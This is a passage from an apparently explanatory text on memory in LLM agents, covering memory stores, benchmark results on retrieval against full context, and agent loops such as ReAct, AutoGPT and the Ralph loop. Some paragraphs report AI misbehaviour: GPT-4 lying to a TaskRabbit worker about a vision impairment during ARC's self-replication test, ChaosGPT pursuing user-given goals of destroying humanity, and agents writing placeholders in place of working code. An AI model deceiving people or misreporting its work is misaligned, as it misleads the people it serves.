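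Nothing in the message contradicts "Sees a dentist in Leeds", so that entry stays, although it may well be out of date within weeks. The update step also can't correct a memory that isn't among the ten the search returns. Errors can also occur earlier, during extraction. If the sentence about York was a line from the user's short story and the model overlooks this, it will record a false address. Chhikara and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for every decision. Today's models should make fewer such mistakes, but they can't restore a detail from a deleted memory unless the harness also kept the conversation.

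A second version of Mem0 stores relationships as a graph, in which the user, Leeds and York are points and a line labelled "lives in" connects the user to a city. When a new line conflicts with an old one, the model marks the old one as invalid but leaves it in place, so the system can still answer questions about the past.

### Linked notes and dated facts

*A-MEM* (2025) takes its structure from the Zettelkasten, a scholar's box of short notes that refer to one another. Each memory becomes a note with keywords, tags, a description of its context, and links to related notes. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a new note can also trigger changes to old ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces this in the published code, which calls a model once to write each note and again to decide on links, when it can also rewrite the context and tags of neighbouring notes.

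This lets the agent reinterpret old information, but it also means one message can alter notes about other matters. After the move to York, the model might relabel a note about the user's job at a Leeds bank as "former employer", even though the user may still work there and commute. Even if the note's original text stays the same, a wrong label can mislead the model because the label also goes into its prompt.

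Zep tracks time in more detail. *ElephantBroker* (2026), which presents a rival system, describes Zep's store as three layers: the raw messages, the facts and entities that a model extracts from them, and summaries of groups of related items. Each fact can have four timestamps, which record when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system stored it, and when the system withdrew it.

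If a user mentions on 10 June that she moved from Leeds to York on 1 June, the store records that "lives in Leeds" stopped being true on 1 June and that the system withdrew it on 10 June. The store can therefore show that she lived in York on 5 June but that the system still had Leeds on that day, which would explain why an agent sent a parcel to the wrong city. The raw messages remain, so a person can check a fact against its source.

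A model still has to work out the dates from the conversation. "I moved recently" gives no date, and any estimate the model makes looks as exact in the database as a date the user supplied. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) argues that Zep records time carefully but ignores it when retrieving. If so, an agent may still receive the Leeds fact first and have to notice from the timestamps that it has expired.

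### Notes in plain files

Many coding agents use a much simpler method and keep their memory in text files. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads two kinds of file at the start of every session. People write the first kind, CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions such as "Run npm test before committing". Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md, a similar file that other coding agents use. The model writes the second kind, its own notes, in a separate folder. Anthropic calls this feature auto memory.

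The folder contains an index called MEMORY.md and one file per topic. The model saves notes on the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, project decisions and deadlines, and where to find outside information. It skips what it can work out from the code. At the start of a session, the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and the model opens topic files when it needs them. When the index gets too long, the harness warns the model, which then has to merge or drop entries and can lose information in the process.

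Agents can use files to keep track of long projects as well as to store preferences. In *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, Anthropic describes a first session that sets up a progress log and a Git repository, which records every saved version of the project's files. Each later session reads the log and the Git history, does one piece of work and leaves an update. According to AI Engineer's (2026) account of a conference talk, the files also include a list of planned features, each marked to show whether it passes its tests. A new session can then see what is finished without a transcript of the earlier ones.

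An agent's notes can be specific. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* quotes notes that Claude Opus 4.6 made while playing a Pokémon game, including a file of lessons from its failures. One entry records that a certain wall is "CONFIRMED SOLID" along its whole length. Later sessions can then skip testing the wall, but if the entry is wrong, they are less likely to find the way through.

The main advantage of plain files is that a person can open, correct or delete them with any text editor. Version history can also recover what an edit removed, but only for files in the repository. Claude Code keeps its auto memory elsewhere on the user's computer, so the project's Git history doesn't cover it. Claude Code also deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so the conversation that would show whether a note is accurate may be gone. The model treats all these files as context.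 Anthropic warns that the model may not follow an instruction in them, and that it may pick either one if two instructions conflict.

### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

Consumer chat products now combine rewritten memories with searches of old chats. In April 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first memory feature, a list of short facts that the model saved during a chat, mostly when the user asked it to. These entries became outdated. In April 2025, the company added a background process called dreaming, which reviews many past chats to determine what to remember. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new system that relies on this process.

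In OpenAI's example, a user mentions an upcoming trip. After the trip, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT goes back to recommending restaurants near the user's home. The update is convenient because it needs no new message from the user, but if the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the process could record a trip that never happened.

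Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details the model can still use, and memory does not retain everything from every conversation. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail, but it searches these only when doing so is likely to improve the reply. Users can switch back to the older list of separate facts where OpenAI offers the option.

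Claude now saves separate topics to memory during a conversation, so a changed deadline is available in the next chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can open, edit or delete each topic. A few organisations still have the earlier version, a summary that the system refreshes every 24 hours. Paying customers can also search past chats, a separate feature that Anthropic describes as RAG. For agents that developers build on its platform, Anthropic offers a version of dreaming that reviews past sessions on a schedule. Developers can let it change the memory automatically or approve the changes first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

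A store can also lack a fact because a policy excludes it. By default, Claude does not save health topics, so Mia's allergy would probably stay out of its memory unless her mother changed the setting. If her mother pays for a plan with chat search, Claude could still find the original message, but only if something in her question led it to search.

She also has to delete memories separately from chats. If she deletes only the chat about the blood test, any memory Claude made from it remains, and Claude can keep using that memory even though its source no longer exists. ChatGPT's saved memories work the same way.

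## Does retrieval extend memory? What the tests show

Researchers test memory by giving a system a long history and asking questions that it can answer only from that history. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with the expected answers, and a second language model usually marks the replies. Researchers have compared retrieval from raw history with putting the whole history into the context window, and with searching memories that a model has rewritten. The results often conflict because they depend heavily on the answering model, the kind of question and how well the researchers set up the search.

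### What the benchmarks ask

LoCoMo consists of ten conversations, each about 16,000 tokens long, in which two people tell each other about their lives over many sessions. Researchers usually score 1,540 questions. Some need a single fact, while others require combining information from several sessions, working with dates or using general knowledge. *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes an example whose expected answer is 16 March 2023, the day a speaker called Gina opened her online clothing store.

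LongMemEval uses chats between a user and an assistant. Its most popular version, LongMemEval-S, has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens. One question, quoted in *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026), is "What is the name of the playlist I created on Spotify?", and the answer is "Summer Vibes". Other questions concern facts that have changed or preferences that should shape a recommendation. For 30 of the 500 questions, the history contains no answer, and the system should decline to give one.

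BEAM includes histories of up to 10 million tokens. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller version, BEAM-100K, with 20 conversations and 20 questions about each. Some questions require a system to list events in order, and others test how it handles contradictory statements. For example, a system might have to list Mia's visits to the allergist in order.

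MEME's 1,188 questions about 100 histories focus on facts that change. In the hardest category, cascade, a change to one fact also changes another. Suppose Mia's mother writes that Mia goes to the after-school club on whichever day her mother works late, and months later writes that her late day has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. If she then asks which day Mia has club, the answer is Thursday, although she never said so directly.

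### How long inputs affect accuracy

Putting the whole history into the context window guarantees that the evidence is there, but the model may still fail to use it. Liu and colleagues named this problem in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They placed the document that answered a question at different positions among irrelevant documents. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy in these tests was better when the document was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. None of the models did equally well at every position.

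*HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found a somewhat different pattern. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and with long inputs they often did worse with text at the very start than with text in the middle. In a chat history, that would make the oldest facts the hardest to use.

Longer input can also reduce accuracy on its own. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) reports tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. All three researchers work at Chroma, which makes a database for embeddings and so benefits if developers choose retrieval.

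Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar decline in *Reconstructing the Right Episode*. They gave GPT-4o-mini entire conversations and asked it multiple-choice questions with four options. Its accuracy fell from 62.5% at 16,000 tokens to 29.8% at 128,000, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the flagship models of late 2026 may do much better.

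### Retrieval against the whole history

Zhou and colleagues found a large advantage for retrieval. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, answered 22.2% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly when given up to 100,000 tokens of each history, and 78.0% when given only the ten messages that best matched the question. On BEAM-100K, the scores were 24.4% with the full history and 56.2% with the best retrieval setup.

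The 100,000-token limit put the full history at a disadvantage because it cut the oldest part of the longer conversations. But it removed only about an eighth of an average LongMemEval-S history. If the answers are spread fairly evenly, that is far too little to explain the 56-point gap, and the model mostly failed to use text that was in its input.

Other models give very different results on the same benchmark:

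| Answering model | Whole history | Retrieval | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 14.0% | 44.7% | Wang |
| Qwen3-30B | 22.2% | 78.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.6% | 59.4% | Dai and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 47.2% | Wang |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.2% | 67.0% | Dai and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.0% | 56.0% | Wang |

The two scores in each row can be compared with each other, but the rows differ in their search settings and sometimes in their questions. Wang used the same search for all three models. On GPT-4o-mini, the difference between retrieval and the whole history was small enough to be chance. Retrieval scored 31 points higher on Sonnet, while the whole history scored 14 points higher on Gemini. The Gemini result comes from only 100 questions, which cover two of the benchmark's six question types.

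Sonnet scored low mainly because in 188 of 300 cases it replied that the history did not contain the information. It gave this reply to the playlist question, but answered "Summer Vibes" when it received about 5,000 tokens of retrieved text instead. Cutting the history to about 47,000 tokens raised its accuracy to 38%, compared with 61% with retrieval on the same questions.

Whether retrieval helps also depends on the kind of question. Using GPT-4o-mini and a better embedding model, Wang found that retrieval answered 87.1% of questions about a fact the user had stated in one session, compared with 70.0% for the whole history. For facts that had changed, the whole history did better, with 71.8% compared with 62.8% for retrieval. A single fact usually sits in one chunk that resembles the question. When a fact has changed, a search may return only the old version, as with Mia and the cashews,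 while the full history contains both.

This advantage can be much larger with a stronger model. When Bao and colleagues ran MEME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full history scored 63.17% and their retrieval system scored 43.19%. Retrieval was slightly ahead on exact recall, at 100% to 97%, but it scored 3.7% on cascade questions, against 48.2% for the full history. A question about Mia's club day doesn't mention her mother's working hours, so a search has little chance of finding the message saying they had changed.

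With GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark, retrieval beat the full history by about ten points. A further test helps to explain the reversal. When Bao and colleagues supplied only the relevant messages in chronological order, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82% of the cascade questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini answered less than 2%. GPT-4o-mini couldn't work out the consequences even when given all the evidence, so it had little to gain from the full history.

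MEME histories contain roughly 32,000 tokens of distracting text, which fit easily in current context windows. At that size, a capable model will probably do better with the whole history than with retrieved parts when a question depends on connections between messages. Retrieval is safer when the model handles long inputs badly, and once the history no longer fits, the system has to select which parts to include.

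### Raw history against rewritten memories

Zhou and colleagues also tested six explicit memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM. None beat the best raw-history retrieval. LightMem, which stores short factual sentences, was the strongest of the six on LongMemEval-S, scoring 64.0% against 78.0% for raw-history retrieval. The gap was much smaller on BEAM-100K, where MemoryBank scored 53.9% and raw-history retrieval scored 56.2%.

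Much of the 14-point lead over LightMem came from a better embedding model. When raw-history retrieval used the same embedding model as LightMem, it scored 63.2%, slightly below LightMem. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran every system with eight search methods and eight limits on retrieved text. Raw history remained the strongest overall, but its lead was modest. With one good embedding model and at most 1,000 tokens of retrieved text, the best raw-history version scored 73.2% on LongMemEval-S, and the best memory system scored 69.0%.

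Wang found the same sensitivity in a smaller test of Mem0. On 88 questions, Mem0 scored 72.7%, while retrieval scored 61.4% with a small embedding model and 73.9% with a better one. A developer choosing by score would therefore pick a different system depending on which embedding model was used.

Raw history beat explicit memory on questions about updated facts, by 88.9% to 79.2% on LongMemEval-S, although keeping facts up to date is supposed to be a particular strength of explicit memory. The comparison favored memory systems, since Zhou and colleagues took the best of six for each question type but the best of only three raw-history versions. Memory systems did better when the history contained no answer, by about 7 points on LongMemEval-S and 15 on BEAM-100K. That may partly be because they store less, which leaves less material for constructing a false answer. Memory systems also helped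 a very small answering model, and they helped larger models on LongMemEval-S when retrieved text was limited to 200 tokens.

Bao and colleagues compared their retrieval system with a larger group of memory systems on LoCoMo, LongMemEval, MEME and a fourth benchmark, MemoryAgentBench. Plain retrieval came first in six of seven combinations of benchmark and answering model. It led by about 5 points on MemoryAgentBench and by less than one on LoCoMo. On LongMemEval it led by 0.13 points, which is less than one question out of 500. These results are good evidence that the other systems' extra machinery adds little on such tests, but much weaker evidence that plain retrieval is better.

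A system called MemMachine won the remaining combination, MEME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 1.52 points. It extracts facts from conversations but also keeps the original text. Plain retrieval did worse on PersonaMem-v2, a separate benchmark about a user's unstated traits and preferences, coming third of seven with 49.6%. EverMemOS, which builds a profile of each user, led with 53.3%. This result fits Letta's argument that some useful facts about a person don't resemble the current question.

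Bao and colleagues also checked how often Mem0 revises its memories. UPDATE and DELETE made up only 4.4% of its 33,902 decisions on LoCoMo, and many of the proposed updates were duplicates or malformed. When they changed every UPDATE to an ADD and ignored every DELETE, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. In this configuration, keeping old memories alongside new ones worked slightly better than having a model try to revise or remove them.

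### Information lost and information not found

When a memory system gives a wrong answer, the rewriting may have removed the fact or the search may have missed it. Zhou and colleagues separated these causes with an oracle test, which replaces the search with BEAM's labels of the messages that support each answer. To test raw history, they gave the model exactly those messages. To test each memory system, they gave the model every stored memory derived from those messages. Any gap between a memory system and raw history therefore points to the rewriting.

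The model answered 77.7% of the questions correctly when given the original messages. It did about as well with MemoryBank (79.5%) and A-MEM (78.8%), but worse with the other four systems: LightMem (68.5%), SimpleMem (62.1%), Mem0 (59.1%) and HyperMem (55.0%). Mem0's score fell most on questions where facts had changed, to 32.5% from 72.5% with the original messages. MemoryBank probably avoided such losses because it stores the original exchanges alongside its summaries.

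When a real search replaced the answer key, scores for MemoryBank and A-MEM fell by 21 to 22 points even at their best settings, and the score for raw history fell by a similar amount. Better search would help these systems more than more elaborate rewriting would. Better search alone could not close the gap for Mem0 or HyperMem, because their stored memories no longer support many of the answers.

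The loss also depends on which model writes the memories, and a stronger model might preserve more. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead of Qwen3-30B, the model used in the main test, Mem0's ordinary score on BEAM-100K rose from 42.7% to 54.2%. The other five systems' scores each changed by less than six points.

Bao and colleagues found a similar result on MEME. GPT-4o-mini scored 61.6% when answering from evidence selected from the original sessions. It scored about 57.5% with the same kind of selection from the stores of their own system and MemMachine, which both keep the original text. Systems that had replaced the text scored much lower.

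### Why earlier papers found retrieval weak

Papers that introduce memory systems usually include plain retrieval as a baseline, a simple method that the new system should beat. Dai and colleagues' baseline scored 49.7% on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, well below the 72.5% of their own system, RecMem. Bao and colleagues reached 89.1% with the same answering model and the same embedding model. They suggest that weak search settings may partly explain why earlier baselines scored so low:

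| Chunk size | Chunks given to the model | Reranker | LoCoMo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,048 tokens | 3 | No | 49.7% |
| 256 tokens | 2 | No | 61.0% |
| 256 tokens | 15 | Yes | 89.1% |

The middle row is the baseline from the paper that introduced Mem0. Chunks of 2,048 tokens divide a LoCoMo conversation into about eight pieces, so a single embedding has to represent many topics. Three such chunks cover only three stretches of the conversation. Dai and colleagues' baseline used about 6,200 tokens per question, more than the roughly 4,800 tokens of evidence that Bao and colleagues supplied, but much of the baseline's text was probably irrelevant. In the same test, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.4% with the whole conversation, so the poor search missed evidence the model could have used.

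Bao and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier evaluations and found similar choices in several of them. One gave the model a single chunk, and another used chunks of 4,096 tokens and scored 30.2% on LoCoMo. A few tuned their searches carefully and lacked only a reranker. Researchers who propose a new memory system have more reason to tune it than the baseline, although the reverse is true of those who argue for plain retrieval.

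Bao and colleagues tested which settings matter by changing them one at a time on MemoryAgentBench, where their system scored 48.32% with GPT-4o-mini. Removing the reranker lowered the score by 3.92 points, and keeping only one chunk lowered it by 11.73. Keeping anywhere from 5 to 60 chunks gave nearly the same result, but keeping 120 lowered the score by 14.57 points. Chunk sizes between 128 and 1,024 tokens made no significant difference. All of these drops are much smaller than the 39-point gap on LoCoMo, and because that is a different benchmark, it remains unclear how much each setting contributed to the gap.

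The way researchers ask for and mark answers also affects the scores. Dai and colleagues kept the answer-length limits common on LoCoMo, which can penalise a correct but wordy reply. When Bao and colleagues asked for the shortest sufficient answer, their score fell to 85.8%, so length explains little of the gap. Published figures can also be unreliable. Mem0's paper gives an overall LoCoMo score of 66.9%, but Bao and colleagues calculated that its scores for the four question types average 62.1% when weighted by the number of questions.

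Differences of this kind can also make memory systems look worse than they are. SimpleMem's published score on LongMemEval is 76.9% with GPT-4.1-mini, but it scored only 46.4% in Zhou and colleagues' test with Qwen3-30B. A comparison is most convincing when the same researchers run both methods with the same models and search settings, as Zhou and colleagues did in their controlled tests.

### Construction time and token cost

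Raw-history retrieval needs only an embedding for each piece of text before it is ready to use. Explicit memory systems also call a language model, often hundreds of times. For an average LongMemEval-S history, Zhou and colleagues measured the following on one high-end graphics processor:

| System | Model calls | Tokens processed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LightMem | 109 | 114,000 | 6 |
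| Mem0 | 418 | 698,000 | 42 |
| A-MEM | 988 | 2,718,000 | 215 |

These figures leave out the time spent computing embeddings. Wang included it and reported that preparing one history took about a minute and one cent with raw-history retrieval, compared with two hours and at least 50 cents with Mem0. The time gap grows as the history gets longer. Bao and colleagues fed a conversation of nearly a million tokens into several systems, one message at a time. Their own system finished in 20 minutes, the next fastest took more than three hours, and the slowest took 27 hours.

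Rewriting the history can save tokens overall if later questions then use fewer of them. In Zhou and colleagues' test, LightMem used about 700 tokens per question, while the most accurate raw-history version used 1,800. At that rate, a user would have to ask about 100 questions about the same history to make up for the 114,000 tokens spent on construction, and the answers would be 14 points less accurate. Mem0 and A-MEM used more tokens per question than raw history on LongMemEval-S, so they would never make up for their construction tokens there.

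Putting in the whole history also requires no preparation, but each question used 95,700 tokens and took 8.7 seconds, compared with 1,800 tokens and 1.1 seconds for retrieval. Reranking adds some delay too. In a test with 110 questions, Bao and colleagues' searches took about 2.3 seconds each and Mem0's about 1.1. The extra delay is small compared with the preparation time, unless a system answers a great many questions about a history that rarely changes.

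RecMem uses fewer tokens by rewriting less. It stores every exchange in its original form and calls a language model only when several similar exchanges have accumulated. With GPT-4o-mini, it used about 202,000 tokens to process a LoCoMo conversation, while Mem0 used 1.2 million, about 77 times the length of the conversation. When Dai and colleagues removed the original exchanges from the search, RecMem's score with GPT-4.1-mini fell from 81.1% to 51.9%.

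### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments used small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-30B. Newer models could change the rankings in either direction. They may use long inputs better, which would favour giving the model the whole history, and may write better memories, which would favour systems such as Mem0. They may also draw better conclusions from raw messages.

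Most of the histories are also short by current standards. A million-token window could hold about 60 LoCoMo conversations or eight LongMemEval-S histories. The tests therefore provide little evidence about accuracy over years of use, where retrieval is hardest to avoid. LongMemEval's conversations are also synthetic, and Wang warns that their wording may resemble the questions more closely than real chats would, which would make search look easier than it is.

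Nearly all the questions ask directly for something in the history. An assistant at work more often gets a request that doesn't mention the fact the right decision depends on. Feng and colleagues built 3,000 questions of this kind. In one, an early message requires new projects to run on a single consumer graphics card or an ordinary processor, and bans models that need a lot of computing power. Much later, the user asks which model to use. The right answer is FastText, but simpler retrieval systems found only part of the earlier discussion and chose models that broke the rule.

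At 128,000 tokens, plain chunk retrieval scored between 24% and 30%, about the same as guessing. Its search found the needed evidence for fewer than 8% of the questions. A carefully tuned search with a reranker raised the score to 56.2% with GPT-4o-mini, ahead of MemGPT at 50.2%. Feng and colleagues' system scored 73.8%. It groups neighbouring messages on the same subject into episodes and retrieves each episode whole, without using a language model to rewrite anything. For these questions, keeping a rule with the surrounding discussion mattered more than condensing it.

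Even this test only asks the system to choose among four options, not to carry out the decision. MemoryArena, a benchmark that Wang describes, measures whether agents complete tasks that depend on earlier sessions, and its results show that external memory can make performance worse. An assistant could name Mia's allergies correctly every time her mother asked, and still add cashews to a party shopping list because the request didn't mention allergies.

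## How a chat model is made to run in a loop

An assistant that makes a party shopping list may have to open a file, check an old message and save the result. Each of these steps takes a separate call to the model, and the harness makes the calls in a cycle called the agent loop. A basic version fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task
repeat:
    output = call the model with context
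    add output to context
    if output has no tool call: stop
    result = run the tool call
    add result to context
    if the tests pass, the budget is spent
       or a person interrupts: stop
```

Only one line of the loop calls the model, and ordinary software does the rest. Many harnesses wait for a person to approve a tool call before running it, but an unattended loop runs it without approval.

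### A shopping list in five steps

Suppose Mia's mother writes, "Make the shopping list for Saturday's party and save it in the family folder." The harness starts with 2,000 tokens, made up of the product's instructions, descriptions of the tools and her request. The run might go like this:

| Step | Tokens read | The model's output | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | Request to open the party plan | The plan: 12 children, cashew curry, rice, cake |
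| 2 | 2,500 | Request to search old chats for "Mia allergy" | 15 chunks, including the message about the blood test |
| 3 | 6,400 | Request to look up a curry without nuts | A recipe with chickpeas and tomatoes |
| 4 | 7,400 | Request to save a list of 14 items | Confirmation that the file exists |
| 5 | 7,700 | A message that the list is ready | Nothing, and the loop ends |

At step 4 the context holds the instructions, the request, the party plan, the old messages and the recipe, in that order. The model reads 26,000 tokens over the whole run, although the context never holds more than about 7,800 at once. The 15 chunks from step 2 account for much of the total, because the harness sends them again at steps 3, 4 and 5.

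The loop doesn't require the model to search for allergies. If it had skipped step 2, it could have saved a list with cashews on it and reported just as confidently that the list was ready.

In this run, the model calls the retrieval tool at step 2. A search before the first call, using the request as the query, would probably return old shopping lists. By step 2, the model has read a menu that includes cashews, which gives it a reason to search for allergies.

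### What ends a run

The shopping list run ends when the model stops requesting tools. This is the simplest rule, but it works only if the model stops when the work is done.

A coding harness can use a project's tests as a separate check, running them after each change and continuing until they pass. The party list has no test, but a short program that rejects any list containing nuts would catch the worst mistake.

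A budget ends the run after a set number of steps, tokens, dollars or hours, whether or not the task is finished. An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to handle parts of the job, and a limit on the first agent alone would not cover them. Nous Research's *Agent loop* describes a harness in which an agent and its subagents share one budget of steps. As the budget runs low, the harness adds a hint to the context so the model can wrap up.

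Finally, a person can stop the program, provided somebody is there to see that it needs stopping.

### ReAct and the evaluators' loop around GPT-4

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop a form that many later agents copied. They used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and put a few worked examples in its prompt. Following the examples, the model wrote a thought and then an action, and the harness ran the action and added the result, called an observation. At step *t* the context was

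cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. A thought counts as an action that changes nothing outside the context. It adds text such as "I need to search for the director, then find her birthplace", which the model can use in later steps.

For questions about Wikipedia, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. If it had not finished, the harness stopped it after seven steps on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several passages, and after five on FEVER, where it had to check claims. Yao and colleagues found that more steps did not help.

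The thoughts improved the results a little. ReAct answered 27.4% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 25.7% for the same loop without thoughts. But the model scored 29.4% when it reasoned in writing without tools. Yao and colleagues read a sample of wrong answers and found that invented facts caused 56% of the failures without tools and none of those with ReAct. However, faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% without tools. In these ReAct failures, the model often kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

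ReAct did much better in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, where it beat systems trained for the game by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for such results. Based on its experiments, it attributes the performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not to the mixing of thoughts and actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. This is a good reason to doubt that the format made models better at planning, but a model still needs some kind of loop to act on what its tools return. Developers now train models to call tools, so agents depend much less on worked examples.

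OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, describes a loop that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, built around early versions of GPT-4. The loop let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

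ARC found the model ineffective at this, though it completed parts of some tasks. In one, it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The tests were preliminary. ARC could not train the model for the task, and the version OpenAI released had a longer context window than the one ARC tested. ARC's evaluation team later became METR, where Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) continued the work with four simple agents.

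The system card also reproduces a ReAct-style prompt from a separate chemistry test, with a format of thoughts, actions and observations. One of the tools searched scientific papers by embedding and summarised the results, so a model could already choose to use retrieval in the middle of a run.

### AutoGPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user entered a name, a role and up to five goals. The model broke the goals into tasks and worked on them by searching the web, handling files and writing code.

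By default, the user approves each of AutoGPT's actions. The manual also describes a continuous mode that runs without approval, but the developers advise against using it. The user can cap the number of steps in this mode or press Ctrl+C to stop the program. AutoGPT saves the agent's state when it stops, so the user can resume the run later.

Within days, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released BabyAGI, which he built around a task list and a vector store, a database that searches text by embedding. The script took the first task on the list, retrieved related earlier work from the store, and called the model to carry out the task. It saved the result, then called the model again to propose new tasks and a third time to put the list in order. The original version had no web search or other tools, so the model could only write text about each task. The script never checked whether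 the user's objective had been met, and each result could add more tasks to the list.

Both programs quickly became famous, and both tended to repeat themselves and lose track of the goal. Part of the cause was their context window of about 8,000 tokens. If each step added 500 tokens, the window was full after 16 steps at most. Once the record of a failed search had dropped out, the model could propose the same search again. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also blamed the limited window for AutoGPT's tendency to stray from its task. A vector store could bring the record back, but only if the harness's search found it.

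Lost records cannot fully explain the repeated steps. ReAct runs were at most seven steps long, so the earlier steps were probably still in the context when the model repeated them. A language model continues text with what is likely to come next, and after two identical steps, that can be a third. The models were also much weaker than today's, and without a person to correct them, they based the next step on a mistaken result.

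These runs were expensive for what they achieved. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens, so a call that filled the window cost about 24 cents. The same input costs about 6 cents with Claude Fable 5.2.

The best-known AutoGPT run was ChaosGPT, in April 2023. An anonymous user gave the agent five goals, including destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets about humankind. It did not obtain a weapon, and had no realistic way to get one by searching the web and posting messages. The goals came from the user, so the run isn't evidence that GPT-4 would have adopted them unprompted. It did show that someone would give an agent such goals almost as soon as the software was available.

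### The Ralph loop

In July 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published a loop that needed only one line of shell script. He named it after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The script gives the text of PROMPT.md to a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish, and then starts a new one with the same text. Each agent runs its own ordinary agent loop, and the script is a second loop around it. Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop* calls the method brute force combined with persistence.

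A new agent's context contains nothing from the previous session, so progress is kept in files, which include the code itself, the specifications, and a list of remaining work in order of priority. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley describes prompting each agent to study the list, choose the most important item and do only that one. Another file holds notes on how to build and run the project, and agents update it when they discover something useful.

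*Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a more controlled version. The agent picks an unfinished task, writes the code and runs the tests. If they pass, it saves the change in Git, marks the task as done and adds a line to a progress log. The harness then clears the context and starts the next pass. Unlike Huntley's single line of script, which has no stopping rule, Osmani's loop ends when the agent writes an agreed completion marker or after a maximum number of passes. Osmani mentions that some developers also store past errors in a vector database so that an agent can retrieve the fix for a similar one, but considers plain files sufficient in many cases.

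The alternative is a single long session. Its context keeps the reasons for earlier decisions and a record of what failed, until compaction replaces them with a summary. But it also keeps every dead end, and Huntley, who worked with a window of about 170,000 tokens, reports that results get worse the more of the window an agent uses. This fits the tests in which models became less accurate as their input grew, though Huntley's evidence is experience with his own projects, not a controlled comparison.

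Because each new agent starts fresh, it has to search for code that earlier agents wrote, and if the search misses something, the agent may write the same feature again. To prevent this, Huntley added an instruction not to assume that anything is missing. Agents also wrote placeholders instead of working features, sometimes despite an instruction in capital letters not to. Huntley warns that users will sometimes wake up to code that doesn't compile, and will have to decide whether to restore an earlier version or write new prompts to fix the current one.

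Clearing the context also does not fix mistakes in the files. Huntley had been building a programming language with Ralph for a month before he noticed that his specification defined one keyword in two conflicting ways, and every new agent had started from that contradiction. The list of remaining work went wrong too, and he deleted and regenerated it several times. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* describes what Huntley calls overbaking, in which a loop left running too long adds strange features, such as support for post-quantum cryptography.

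Huntley calls the method hands-off, but he also describes watching the output for bad patterns so he could adjust the prompt. His results therefore came partly from his supervision.

### What a long loop costs

Fresh starts also change the cost. In a single session of 100 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, the model reads 10.1 million tokens in total, as in the 100-turn conversation earlier, because the harness resends the whole context at every step.

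Suppose ten agents do ten steps each. Each agent reads 110,000 tokens in this way, so all ten read 1.1 million. A fresh agent also needs the specifications and the task list. If these take 10,000 tokens and are read at every step, they add another million over the 100 steps, for a total of 2.1 million. One long session with the same files reads 11.1 million.

The table uses OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, which are $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached tokens, and $10 per million tokens written to the cache. Anthropic also charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2. The table leaves out the cost of the model's output.

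| | Tokens read | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session of 100 steps | 11.1 million | $88.80 | $6.46 |
| Ten sessions of 10 steps | 2.1 million | $16.80 | $3.72 |

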